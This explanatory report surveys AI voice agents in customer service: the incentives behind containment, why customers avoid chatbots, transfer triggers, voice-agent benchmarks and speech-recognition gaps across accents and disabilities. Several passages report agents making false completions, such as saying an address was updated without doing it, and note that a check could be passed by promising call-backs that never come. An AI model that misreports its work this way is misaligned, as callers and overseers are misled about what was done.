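They then ran an online experiment in which 273 people played the representative, earning 100 points for each solved request. Some also lost 10 points for each transfer. People who faced this penalty transferred about 14 percentage points less often than others whose financial incentive to transfer was equally strong. Loss aversion did not fully account for the difference. The researchers think it more likely that people who found the sums difficult followed a simple rule of avoiding transfers. The gap shrank to two percentage points when the right choice was more obviously profitable.

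Software need not have this bias, but its instructions can introduce it. An instruction to transfer "only as a last resort" gives no measure of how bad a failed attempt is, so the agent cannot weigh a failed attempt against a transfer.

Shumsky and Pinker had already shown in theory that bonuses based only on referral rates do not always produce the best result for the firm, because the gatekeeper knows its own ability and the difficulty of each case and the firm does not. They found that a bonus for the number of customers served may also be needed. A company that buys a voice agent may be in a similar position, because the vendor often knows more than the company does about which calls the agent handles badly. If the contract pays for each contained call, the vendor earns nothing by finding out which callers should have reached a person sooner.

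Containment is easy to collect and still has uses. Managers can use it to estimate how many calls will reach their staff, which they need to know for the next day's rota. On a line that gives out opening hours, a caller who hangs up after hearing the answer has probably got what they wanted, so the containment rate should be close to the resolution rate. Some pressure against transfers is also reasonable, since every unnecessary one lengthens the wait for callers who do need a person. McKinsey argues more broadly for automating simple calls, such as order tracking and password resets, because callers get an answer at any hour and a surge in calls doesn't create a queue.

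The problem comes mostly from using containment as the only measure. McKinsey suggests basing agents' rewards on repeat calls, the total cost of resolution, the staff time saved, and how satisfied the agent's callers are compared with those served by people. In the staffing example, subtracting the 7,000 repeat calls would lower the containment rate from 70% to 63%. The true resolution rate is 56%, because another 7,000 callers gave up without ringing back.

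### Choosing between a bot and a queue

Many callers want to speak to a person from the start. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, investigated why in three online experiments, all on text chatbots.

The researchers first surveyed 400 people about a recent contact with customer service. Of those who used a chatbot, 77–79% had waited less than a minute, compared with 24–33% of those who dealt with a person. But chatbots solved only 34–42% of requests, while human agents solved 79–87%. Some of these answers date from 2023 or earlier, when chatbots were weaker than in 2026.

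In the first experiment, participants chose repeatedly between queueing for a person who would certainly solve the request and using a chatbot that answered immediately but might fail. If the chatbot failed, they then had to queue for a person. If every stage lasts 20 seconds and the bot works half the time, both routes take 40 seconds on average. The researchers varied the bot's success rate, its speed and the wait after a failure, so that the bot was faster in some choices and the person in others. Each participant made 33 choices and then sat through three of them, picked at random, before collecting a fixed payment, so bad choices made them wait longer for the same money. The analysis covers 597 people.

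Participants chose the bot more often when it was better, but even where it was faster on average, its share was 10 to 70 percentage points below the 100% expected if people cared only about saving time. To find out why, the researchers gave some participants the same choice without mentioning bots or people, and gave others a version in which one route always had two stages of known length. Even in this last version, with no bot and no risk, participants chose the two-stage route only 4.3 to 4.5 times out of 11, when saving time alone would have meant 5.5. Uncertainty about the wait reduced that route's share further.

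Kagan and colleagues call this reluctance "gatekeeper aversion". The chatbot label itself mattered less, with no detectable effect when stages averaged 20 seconds and a modest effect when they averaged 40. In a separate test, where the bot and the person followed the same process and had the same success rate, 49 of 100 participants chose the person.

However, labels on a screen probably understate the dislike of bots. In another experiment, research assistants played the human representative in a live chat, and the bot's share fell by 7 points compared with the version that used labels alone. It fell by about 10 points when participants had to hold down a button throughout the human service, which made the two routes feel more different. The effect could be larger on the phone, where callers can often hear whether they are talking to a machine, but none of the experiments used voice.

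Contrary evidence suggests that people dislike bots even when they work equally well. The University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) describes experiments by Castelo and colleagues in which participants completed transactions with either a human or a bot and then rated the service. Some participants were told that their bot was human, and ratings reflected whether people believed they had dealt with a human or a bot. In one experiment, a bot that was much faster than a person overcame the bias. The two sets of results are compatible if people choose a route mainly by how long and uncertain it looks, but judge the company afterwards by whether it seemed to be saving money at their expense. According to Kagan and colleagues, Castelo attributes the bias to that suspicion.

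Two changes reduced some of the reluctance to use the bot without making it better at solving requests, though each worked at only one of the two stage durations. When stages were long, telling participants the average total time for each route raised the share who chose the bot by up to 20 percentage points. When stages were short, a bot that admitted it could not solve a request was chosen 5 to 10 points more often than one that always proposed an answer, right or wrong.

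The researchers then used the choices to simulate a contact centre. Giving customers a 10% shorter wait than others after a bot had failed them cut staffing costs by up to 14.7%, because more people were willing to try the bot first. Combining this with honest failure messages and time estimates saved up to 19.7%. Savings peaked at moderate waiting times, and the measures made little difference when queues were very short or very long. The journal version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, puts more weight on the argument that a firm will choose the wrong level of staffing and investment if it ignores this aversion and expects customers to minimise their waiting time.

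Participants in these experiments had no real problem to solve, waited seconds rather than half an hour, and knew the bot's exact success rate. Callers usually don't know any of the odds and may not be able to choose between the bot and a person. The results still suggest that someone who says "representative" in the first five seconds may object less to the machine than to having to explain everything twice. In a survey Dada and colleagues conducted for their model, customers preferred transfers with an introduction over transfers without one, even if it meant a longer wait.

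### Ways to trigger a transfer

The condition for referring a call depends on p and f, which aren't known during the call. Systems estimate them from the agent's confidence, the subject of the call or the caller's mood.

Confidence is the most direct estimate of p. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that has low confidence and conflicting evidence declares that it is abstaining and gives a reason, such as insufficient evidence or lack of authority. The protocol's "Coordinator" records the abstention and opens an escalation to a suitable person or group. Managers can then count the reasons, and many abstentions for lack of evidence may point to a missing tool or an incomplete knowledge base. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) argues that a high handover rate is not in itself a sign of failure, and that the system should start the handover before a frustrated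 user has to demand it. However, an agent can be confidently wrong. When it makes a false completion, it reports success, so a rule based on its stated confidence will not catch the error.

An agent with low confidence does not always have to transfer the caller. In one *CHAP* example, a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling only one, and the agent sends a quick question to a human colleague and then finishes the task itself. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) considers whether agents that can change records should carry on, ask the customer a clarifying question, or spend more time reasoning before an irreversible step. For the caller with the new address, asking "Did you say one-four or four-zero?" is quicker than making them wait in a queue for a person.

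Fixed rules by topic suit calls where a mistake would do serious harm. For example, a company may decide that people must handle every call about a bereavement or suspected fraud, however capable the agent seems. Such rules are predictable and easy to audit, but they depend on the agent recognising the topic, and they transfer some callers the agent could have helped.

Rules can also restrict the agent's discretion during a conversation. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent in which a language model's output and other signals can trigger a proposal to hand over, but fixed rules determine whether the handover happens. The rules use running counts of clarifying questions and requests for a person, so one keyword is not enough to trigger a transfer. This avoids needless transfers when a caller merely mentions "an agent", but it could also delay a transfer for someone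 who has clearly asked for a person once. The counts reset when the subject changes, so a caller who asks for a person about a delivery and then brings up a refund might have to start again.

Transferring callers when software detects frustration responds to their experience, but the transfer tends to come late. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied text chats on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. Workers in one group supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests (less than 10% of all chats). They took over when software alerted them to a problem beyond the agent's ability or to an angry customer, or when they judged it necessary themselves.

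The takeover preserved the quality of service after technical alerts but was less effective after frustration alerts. Workers also tried less hard after frustration alerts, sending fewer messages, asking for less information and offering fewer solutions. Quality suffered less when workers had stepped in early on their own initiative. The researchers conclude that a conversation is already hard to repair by the time software detects anger.

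That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to supervise the agent or not, but it did not randomly assign chats to different triggers, so customers who became angry may have had worse problems to begin with. Pay may also have played a part, since the quality bonus on workers' other chats apparently did not apply to chats the agent could handle. Customers also rated only 17% of chats.

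Frustration is also hard to measure. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an AI triage agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team. Its handovers had precision above 90%, meaning that more than nine in ten were warranted, and recall above 90%, meaning that fewer than one in ten callers who needed a person were left with the agent. Automated and human ratings agreed in 76–92% of cases on objective criteria, but in only about 60% on qualities such as empathy and frustration. An anger threshold for handovers would therefore depend heavily on who or what did the rating.

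None of these triggers takes account of the queue, although a longer wait makes a transfer less worthwhile. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) models a service that learns how effective its chatbot and its staff are while deciding how much to automate and which queue its limited staff should serve. In principle, such a system could let the voice agent keep working on a call for longer when the wait is an hour and transfer sooner when representatives are free. But an understaffed company could use the same rule to justify never transferring anyone.

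A company can check afterwards whether its trigger worked, whichever one it uses. *SCOPE* (2026) turns a written escalation policy into two questions about a text conversation: did the policy require a human, and did the agent's last reply connect the customer with one? The agent passes if the answers match, so it fails if it keeps a customer it should have transferred or transfers one needlessly. Telling the customer that a human will be in touch counts as an escalation, but giving out a phone number does not. On a phone line, an agent could therefore pass by promising a call-back that never came, unless the company also checked its record of outgoing calls.

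## Tests with simulated callers

The condition for referring a caller depends on p, the chance that the agent solves the problem. Companies often don't know p for their own phone lines, but researchers can estimate it in a controlled test. They invent a customer with a problem, have a program play that customer in a simulated phone call, and check the company's records to see whether the agent solved the problem, so a false completion counts as a failure.

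On τ-Voice, a test that several developers cite, the top score rose from 30% to more than 80% in just over a year. In newer tests with harder tasks, the best systems still failed about one third to two thirds of the time.

### How τ-Voice works

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks from an earlier test for text agents. All but one of the researchers work at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. The tasks cover retail orders (114), airline bookings (50) and telecom accounts (114). Each task has instructions for the caller, a company policy, tools for the agent and an answer key that shows what the database should contain at the end. In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address.

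A language model writes the caller's lines, including fillers such as "um", and a speech synthesiser reads them in one of seven voices. The simulator can add traffic noise, barking dogs, coughs and remarks meant for someone else in the room. It compresses the sound to telephone quality and can drop about 2% of it, as a poor connection might. While the agent is talking, a language model decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt. The caller and the agent exchange sound in slices of 200 milliseconds, so they can talk over each other. The simulated clock stops while the caller's model composes a reply, so the researchers can use a capable model that would be too slow for a live call.

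After the call, software compares the database with the answer key. If a task also requires the agent to tell the caller something, a language model checks whether it did. The main score is pass@1, the share of tasks the agent completes correctly on a single attempt.

Ray and colleagues tested three speech-to-speech models, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, under two conditions, both with telephone-quality sound. The "clean" calls had American voices, no background noise and no interruptions. The "realistic" calls had varied accents, background noise, a poorer connection and callers who interrupted.

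### The first results

GPT-5, a text model that reasons before it answers, completed 85% of the tasks in writing. The voice systems completed 31–51% of them on clean calls and 26–38% on realistic ones.

| Tasks | GPT-5, text | OpenAI voice, clean / realistic | Google voice, clean / realistic | xAI voice, clean / realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81% | 71% / 45% | 45% / 30% | 48% / 39% |
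| Airline | 83% | 48% / 40% | 28% / 30% | 46% / 36% |
| Telecom | 90% | 28% / 21% | 20% / 18% | 58% / 40% |
| Average | 85% | 49% / 35% | 31% / 26% | 51% / 38% |

Most of the gap between text and voice was already present on clean calls. Much of this early gap may have arisen because voice agents have to answer quickly. A text agent can reason for as long as it needs to, while a caller who hears nothing for ten seconds may think the line has gone dead. Mishearing cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1, a text model without a separate reasoning stage, scored only 54%, barely more than the best voice system.

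The researchers added the disturbances to the retail calls one at a time to separate their effects. Accents lowered the average score by 10 percentage points, interruptions and other conversational disturbances by 7, and noise by 4. The effects varied widely between companies' systems. Accents lowered xAI's score by 18 points and OpenAI's by 11, but Google's by only 1. Interruptions lowered OpenAI's score by 14 points and Google's by 11, while xAI's rose by 4. That rise is probably due to chance, since 4 points is only about five of the 114 tasks.

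The accent results call for some caution because the voices were synthetic. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, adapted its voice descriptions from Sierra's public ones and includes them in its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. One describes a man from Dhaka with a strong Bengali accent whose speech is slow and "sounds like it is coming from far away". If Sierra's own voices followed similar descriptions, some of the measured effect of accent may be due to how distant the speaker sounds. Speech-recognition studies that use real speakers are better evidence of how much accents matter.

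OpenAI's system cut callers off in 14% of their turns, Google's in 21% and xAI's in 84%. (Ray and colleagues once describe Google's rate as the lowest, but their table shows that OpenAI's was lower.) OpenAI's system also reacted fastest, in 0.9 seconds, but it correctly ignored only 6% of coughs, murmurs of "mm-hmm" and remarks to other people. If a caller told a child to wait, the agent would probably stop and answer.

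### What went wrong in 91 failed calls

Two reviewers identified the first serious mistake in each of 91 failed calls. They chose two kinds of task. Text models could do the first kind, but most voice systems failed at it on clean calls. Most voice systems could do the second kind on clean calls but failed at it on realistic ones. The sample therefore overrepresents problems specific to voice.

The agent made the first serious mistake in 77 of the 91 calls, and the simulated caller made it in the other 14. Of the 77 agent mistakes, 29 were logic errors, such as forgetting the second half of a request, and 26 were transcription errors. Another 12 were hallucinations, in which the agent made something up. In the remaining 10, the agent stopped responding or ran out of time.

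Identity checks were the most common obstacle. The agents were instructed to ask callers to spell names and email addresses, but they still got letters wrong. One wrong letter is enough to fail the whole task, because the agent then cannot open the customer's record or do anything else. On realistic calls, some agents went silent after several failed checks.

In one false completion, the agent told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without making a tool call. Ray and colleagues don't count false completions separately, but they would fall among the 12 hallucinations, so they were the first serious mistake in at most 13% of the reviewed calls. They could also have occurred later in calls, after other mistakes.

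The main score treats a false completion like any other failure. An agent that says "I'm sorry, I can't find your account" fails the task, and so does one that falsely says the address has changed, but only the first agent's caller knows to try again. A retailer choosing between two agents with the same score would want to know which way each tends to fail.

### From 30% to more than 80%

Sierra's blog post about the test, *𝜏-voice*, tracks the best score over time. OpenAI's model of August 2025 completed 30% of the tasks. In April 2026, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 completed 67%. Most of the rise came in one 29-point jump over about two months, when xAI released a speech model that reasons before it acts. That jump supports the idea that voice systems had been weak at reasoning as well as at hearing.

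OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, with GPT-6 Astra as its background model, scored 82% on the public leaderboard in autumn 2026, about the level of the best text models at the start of the year. OpenAI reported 86.2%, and *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites Sierra for 84.7% on the English tasks. The figures may differ because of different runs and ways of averaging. For example, OpenAI gives each of the three domains equal weight, so an airline task counts for more than twice as much as a retail one.

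Artificial Analysis got a lower score for the same combination. The Chinese edition of its leaderboard, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, showed 74.5% in late November 2026. Phonic 1, made by Phonic, led with 79.9%.

| Period | System | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI's first gpt-realtime model | 30% | Sierra |
| Early 2026 | xAI's Grok voice agent | 38% | Ray and colleagues |
| April 2026 | xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 67% | Sierra |
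| Autumn 2026 | GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | 82% | Public leaderboard |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | 74.5% (version 2.0) | Artificial Analysis |
| November 2026 | Phonic 1 | 79.9% (version 2.0) | Artificial Analysis |

The last two figures come from a revised test, version 2.0. According to Artificial Analysis, it has 50 tasks in each domain, a newer language model as the caller and only two caller voices. Its operators discard and repeat any call in which the simulated caller contradicts its instructions, because that fault would otherwise count against the agent. Scores on the two versions are not comparable. Only GPT-Live-1 gets extra instructions to pass reasoning and tool calls to its background model.

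OpenAI opened a newer model, GPT-Live-1.1, to developers on 19 November 2026. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), reports that it handles letters and digits better. That could help with identity checks, but the late-November leaderboard had no score for the model.

### One model with two scores

Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 scores 67.3% on Sierra's leaderboard, but Artificial Analysis measured 52.1%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a May 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Both figures come from the first version of the test. A score of 67% on 278 tasks has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 15-point difference.

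The set-ups differ in two documented ways. Sierra keeps its official caller voices secret so that developers cannot tune their systems to them, and Artificial Analysis made its own from Sierra's public descriptions. Artificial Analysis also averages the three newest trials where it has them, which reduces the effect of a lucky run on the score.

The large gap seems to be specific to Grok. Other models did not consistently score lower on the Artificial Analysis version, as they should have if it were simply harder. OpenAI's August 2025 model scored 30.4% on it, against 30% in Sierra's results. The OpenAI model that Ray and colleagues put at 35% scored 38.8%, and what appears to be the Google model they put at 26% scored 22.8%.

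The caller voices are a plausible cause, since accents lowered an earlier Grok model's score more than either rival's. A new set of accented voices might have hurt Grok while barely affecting the others. Running the same model with both sets would show whether the voices were the cause. Until someone does, a difference of a few points between two models on τ-Voice is weak evidence that one would do better with a particular company's customers.

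### Harder tests

In the original τ-Voice tasks, the agent's instructions include the company's policy. At a real bank, the agent might have to find the relevant rule among hundreds of pages. A spoken banking test recreates this with 97 tasks and a library of 698 documents, which the agent searches during the call. The score reported for voice agents in autumn 2026 was 32%. With one attempt at each of the 97 tasks, the margin of error is about nine points, but the score is still far below the 82% for retail, airline and telecom calls.

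Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026), in *DUPLEXWORLD*, also withheld the rules from the agent's instructions. Their callers ring a bank, insurer, travel company, healthcare provider or logistics firm after self-service has turned them away, and the agent isn't allowed to transfer them. In a sixth setting, the agent guides a pedestrian through a city. The researchers scored 3,825 conversations with five systems. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 came first with a pass@1 of 0.490, followed by OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 with 0.433. The study dates from August 2026, the month before OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers, so it doesn't show how the newest designs would perform.

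Scores depended heavily on subject matter. One system scored 0.200 in one setting and 0.674 in another under the same test method. A retailer therefore cannot assume that a good result on airline bookings will carry over to deliveries.

*DUPLEXWORLD* also shows that results depend heavily on how success is defined. Grok's conversations ended in the right state 78% of the time, but only 49% passed. To pass, an agent may also have to take specified actions, or say or refuse particular things. On the pedestrian tasks, the route must be reasonably direct. The stricter standard makes sense for a bank, where giving a customer the wrong reason for a refusal can do harm even if the account ends up in the right state.

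The software company ServiceNow designed EVA-Bench to score accuracy and the caller's experience separately. Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* explains that each scenario runs three times, so the test also measures consistency. None of the 12 systems tested scored above 0.5 on both accuracy and experience. Anyone who chooses an agent by how pleasant a demonstration call sounds may therefore get an inaccurate one.

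Full-Duplex-Bench began as a test of turn-taking, and its third version adds tool calls. It uses recordings of people who hesitate and correct themselves, which test hearing more realistically than synthetic speech does. In *FDB v3 demo*, six systems scored between 0.41 and 0.60 on pass@1, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime scored highest. It chose the right tool 88% of the time but filled in the right details only 68% of the time, and the other five systems were also better at choosing tools than at filling in details. For the caller who has moved house, this would mean an agent that selects the tool for changing the delivery address but enters the wrong address.

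The cascaded pipeline in that test never missed its turn to speak, but it scored only 0.45 and was the slowest, at about ten seconds. The systems date from 2025 and early 2026, and one pipeline cannot represent all cascaded designs. Unlike a simulated caller, a fixed recording cannot answer if the agent asks "Did you say one-four or four-zero?", so the test gives no credit for asking the caller to clarify, which is the most useful thing an unsure agent can do.

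Callers also change their minds while the agent is working. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent (He et al.) built this into 140 test conversations, some with tool calls that take up to a minute. In some cases, the caller makes five requests and then adds one, withdraws one or asks for one to come first. The best of five commercial systems delivered all the required results in only 55% of these cases. When callers interrupted a spoken answer, four of the five systems left out at least 23% of the information on average. GPT-Live-1 was one of the five, but it used a different background model from the one used for its 82% result.

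Sometimes more than one person is on the call, for example when a couple puts a phone on speaker to sort out a shared booking. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 800 cases in which simulated people share one audio channel. An agent succeeds only if it deals correctly with everyone's requests and respects everyone's privacy, so it may have to refuse one person's request if it needs another's approval. The best of 13 systems succeeded in 62.24% of cases without tools. Of the four that could also use tools, the best succeeded in 65.44% of the cases that required them. GPT-Live was not tested.

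Groups of four to seven people were harder than groups of two or three. Separating overlapping speech and labelling the speakers helped one open model considerably, but the model still failed 69% of the time, so telling the voices apart is only part of the difficulty. Many of the scenarios, such as controlling a shared smart home, are unlike support calls, but any contact centre that takes calls about joint accounts also faces the authority problem.

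### The same model with different software

Scores on these tests depend on the whole system, including the software around the model. Wang, Cai and colleagues (October 2026) showed this in *Jarvis* by testing a small open speech model paired with a background model. The two models completed 29 of the 278 τ-Voice tasks (10%) when connected by existing coordinating software called Qwen Audio Agent, and 192 (69%) when connected by the researchers' own software, Jarvis.

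Coordination matters most when callers correct themselves while the background model is working. A poorly coordinated system may carry out the old plan, apply the correction to a different request, or read out an outdated answer.

Jarvis keeps numbered versions of every request. When the caller says something new, a decision model chooses from a list of operations, such as revising version 3 of the request or cancelling it. Ordinary code then checks whether that version is still current, and ignores the operation if the caller has since replaced the version. If the decision model gives its choice a probability below 0.8, Jarvis changes nothing and lets the background model answer or ask the caller a question. Jarvis also rechecks each plan before carrying it out, and records an answer as delivered only when the caller has heard all of it.

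The comparison probably exaggerates the gain a mature product would get from better software, because 10% is a very low starting point and the researchers were testing their own system against a competitor's. Scores also depend on the background model. On version 2.0 of τ-Voice, GPT-Live-1 scored 74.5% with GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort but 59.3% with another OpenAI model, Sol, at low effort. A retailer that licenses GPT-Live-1 and chooses a cheaper background model is unlikely to get the 74.5% score.

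### Three successes in a row

A contact centre handles the same kinds of request thousands of times, so it matters whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. The usual measure of this is pass^k, the probability that the agent completes the same task correctly in all k attempts.

If attempts are independent, an agent with an average success rate of 82% can have a pass^3, the chance of three successes in a row on the same task, anywhere from about 55% to 82%. It is higher when the failures are concentrated in particular tasks. An agent with an 82% chance of success on every task has a pass^3 of 0.82³, or about 55%. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and has a 64% chance on the other half has the same average, but its pass^3 is (1 + 0.64³) / 2, or about 63%. An agent that always succeeds on 82% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^3 of 82%.

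Concentrated failures are easier to manage. A company using the second agent could send the difficult half of its calls straight to human representatives and let the agent handle the rest almost without error. This wouldn't work with the first agent, because any call might be the one in five or six that goes wrong.

The standard way to estimate pass^k is to run each task several times and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. *DUPLEXWORLD* uses five runs per task. If a task succeeds in four of them, its estimated pass^3 is 40%, because 4 of the 10 possible groups of three runs contain only successes.

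On EVA-Bench, the same system often handled a scenario correctly on one call and failed it on another. For accuracy, the median gap between succeeding at least once in three attempts and succeeding all three times was 44 percentage points. A company that tries each type of call only once before launch would miss much of this inconsistency.

There is some evidence that τ-Voice failures cluster in particular tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau-Voice* analysed 8,382 results from six systems with a simple statistical model that estimates each system's ability and each task's difficulty, adjusting for the test condition. Given one success and one failure not used to fit the model, it gave the success the higher probability about 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from differences between systems, so it doesn't prove that a company could identify risky calls in advance. But it is a reason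 to expect a pass^3 above the 55% that would result if failures were spread evenly across tasks.

### What simulated callers leave out

Simulated callers are easier to deal with than many customers. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated caller in τ-Voice is more patient than real people and has a perfect memory. It can give its order number at once, and it doesn't hang up in anger after three failed identity checks. Tool calls also return instantly, so the test does not measure how callers react to a slow order system. The caller reads the agent's words as text, so a badly pronounced street name would not confuse it, although the reviewers could understand the agent in all 91 failed calls. All the tasks are in English.

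The simulator can also make a test harder than it should be. It caused 14 of the 91 failures, for example by ending a call too early. The tasks may also contain mistakes. According to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original text version have known problems, such as wrong answer keys. τ-Voice took its tasks from a later version, where GPT-5 completed 83% of the airline tasks in writing, so most of them must be possible. Faulty tasks could still limit the highest possible score, which makes it hard to tell whether a system that scores 85% has much room to improve.

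Voice agents complete more tasks in tests with human callers, mainly because the tasks are easier. In the Speech Agent Arena, run by Artificial Analysis, people follow a short scenario such as booking a dental check-up or ordering two pizzas. The best system completed 94.7% of these tasks, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 at high reasoning effort completed 91.5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The same OpenAI model scores 45.7% on τ-Voice. Arena participants are not booking real appointments, and the figures exclude conversations in which they strayed from the scenario.

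People don't necessarily prefer the voice agent that completes the most tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, each participant tries two unnamed systems and picks one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at minimal reasoning effort had the highest preference rating but completed only 74.6% of tasks. OpenAI's August 2025 model completed 89.4%, yet the ratings imply that people would choose Google's model over it about 64% of the time. Callers on a live phone line may likewise give higher satisfaction scores to an agent with a pleasant voice.

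The pass rates in these tests don't predict how well an agent will do on a particular company's phone line. Researchers choose the tasks to separate good systems from bad ones, while a retailer's calls may be mostly simple questions about where a parcel is. The retailer's agent could do much better than 82% on those and much worse on disputed refunds. Sierra has published the code, so a company could put its own policies and typical requests into the simulator before launch, though it would still have to guess how patient its callers are.

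Companies with a commercial interest wrote many of these tests. Sierra and ServiceNow sell customer-service software, some of the *DUPLEXWORLD* researchers work for the data company Centific, and Tencent staff worked on both *Jarvis* and *Joi-Bench-Task*. Publishing the tasks and code lets outsiders check the work, but it also lets developers tune their systems to the tasks, even if the official caller voices stay secret.

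Developers can also choose how to present their results. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 improved on GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench, with large gains in how quickly and naturally it takes turns. Artificial Analysis runs parts of the benchmark's first two versions, on which GPT-Live-1 with Astra scored 94.9% and GPT-Realtime-2.1 at high effort scored 95.7%. Both results can be correct, because the Artificial Analysis score covers pauses, turn-taking and interruptions but not speed. A buyer who saw only OpenAI's figure would expect a much larger difference in those three areas than the independent test found.

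## Tests of speech recognition and tone of voice across different callers

The simulated callers in τ-Voice had synthetic accents, so recordings of real people are better evidence of which callers a voice agent is likely to mishear. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best recognisers made few mistakes with speakers who had standard accents, but more with Black Americans, people who speak English as a second language, very old people and people with speech disabilities. Most of the recordings came from headsets, mobile devices or online videos. Phone lines carry a narrower range of frequencies, so error rates on real calls could well be higher.

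### Accent and dialect

In a widely cited 2020 study, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers and found that the word error rate was about twice as high for Black American speakers as for white ones. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, note that the gap in that study was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, which suggested that the systems had more trouble with pronunciation than with vocabulary.

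In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models trained on more speech had closed such gaps, using 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 and eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that produced the most errors. The gap shrank significantly in only two of the eight sets. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English. One system did 65 points worse on a minority accent than the system released before it.

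The gap is larger than most callers with an accent would experience because it is based on the worst-recognised accent in each set. The 16 systems also include research models built for other purposes, such as covering many languages, so the trend doesn't show how much any one supplier has improved.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same sentences. All nine had their highest error rate with Black speakers. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had a much smaller gap, with 10.3% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, mainly because it did badly with white speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B would still make slightly fewer errors with a Black caller, although its threefold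 gap looks worse than the twofold gap reported in 2020.

Mojarad and Tang studied how two features of African American English affect speech recognition, using 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. The features were dropping a final consonant, as in "tes'" for "test", and omitting "is" or "are", as in "she happy". Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. Dropped consonants mostly caused errors in the word itself and barely changed the error rate for the whole utterance. If a caller says "Wes' Street" for "West Street", the system could therefore get the address wrong even when the rest of the transcript is nearly perfect.

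For second-language speakers, the choice of recogniser matters about as much as the accent. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) at Hume AI, which sells voice AI, tested 40 recognisers on clips from online videos. The ten best systems had error rates of 4.4–7.0% for native speakers and 6.6–13.0% for speakers from places such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines, where many people use English as a second language. The test used only ten clips per accent, so the results for any single accent are rough.

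Some recognisers also add words that nobody said. On Indian-accented recordings, Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper-large-v3 had a higher error rate (19.0%) than a much smaller Whisper model (17.6%), and about half of the larger model's errors were added words. It transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". Silence made some models more likely to add words. When the researchers inserted a silence a quarter as long as the recording, the smallest Whisper model's error rate rose about fourfold for African accents and barely changed for Canadian ones. This could matter on the phone, because callers often go quiet while they look for an order number.

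Speech-to-speech models don't need to produce a transcript, so researchers test whether the models understand what is said. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* reports a 2026 audit in which OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken comprehension questions correctly in a General American voice and 88.1% in a Mandarin-accented one. The voices appear to be synthetic, but the result suggests that differences in performance between accents can persist without a transcript.

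Group averages also hide differences between members of the group. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), AssemblyAI's recogniser had an average error rate of 7.9% for one native Arabic speaker and 3.4% for another. A company that checks only its agent's average error rate for each accent group could miss the callers the agent understands least accurately.

### Age, disability and language

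Errors rise most among the very old. In *WildElder* (2025), a test on Chinese speech, error rates were fairly stable for speakers aged 70 to 85 and markedly higher after that. Older callers don't necessarily need special software, though. General multilingual recognisers did better with older Dutch adults than models tuned to older Dutch speech, as van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) found in *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*

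Illness can affect speech recognition accuracy more than age does. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports that Whisper was less accurate for older adults with dementia, and links the errors to features such as quieter speech. Callers with dementia may also be less likely to notice when an agent repeats a detail incorrectly.

Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested six commercial services on interviews with 321 people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and 216 people without it. All six did worse on the speakers with aphasia. The transcripts date from October 2023, so current services may do better.

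Dysarthria, or poor control of the muscles used for speech, can make speech recognition unusable. Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*. The leading services had error rates of about 1–2% for people with mild dysarthria, but every service exceeded 51% for people with severe dysarthria. The severe group had only four speakers, but they wore head-mounted microphones, which pick up speech more clearly than most phones do. An ordinary voice agent would have been unusable for them with any of the eight services.

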